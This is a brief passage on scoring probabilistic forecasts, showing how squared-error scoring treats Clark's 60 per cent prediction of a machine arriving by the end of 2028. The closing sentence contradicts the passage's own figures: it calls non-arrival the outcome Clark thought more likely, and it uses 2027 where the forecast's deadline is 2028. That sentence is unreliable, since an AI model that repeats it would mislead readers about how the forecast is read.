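Clark's forecast gives a probability, which makes it fairer than Simon's "within ten years" but harder to refute. A common way to score such a forecast is to square the difference between the probability and the result, counting the result as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Clark's 60 per cent would score 0.16 if the event happens by the end of 2028 and 0.36 if it doesn't, while someone who knew nothing and said 50 per cent would score 0.25 either way. One result isn't enough to distinguish bad luck from bad judgment, and if 2027 passes without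 such a machine, that will be the outcome Clark thought more likely.
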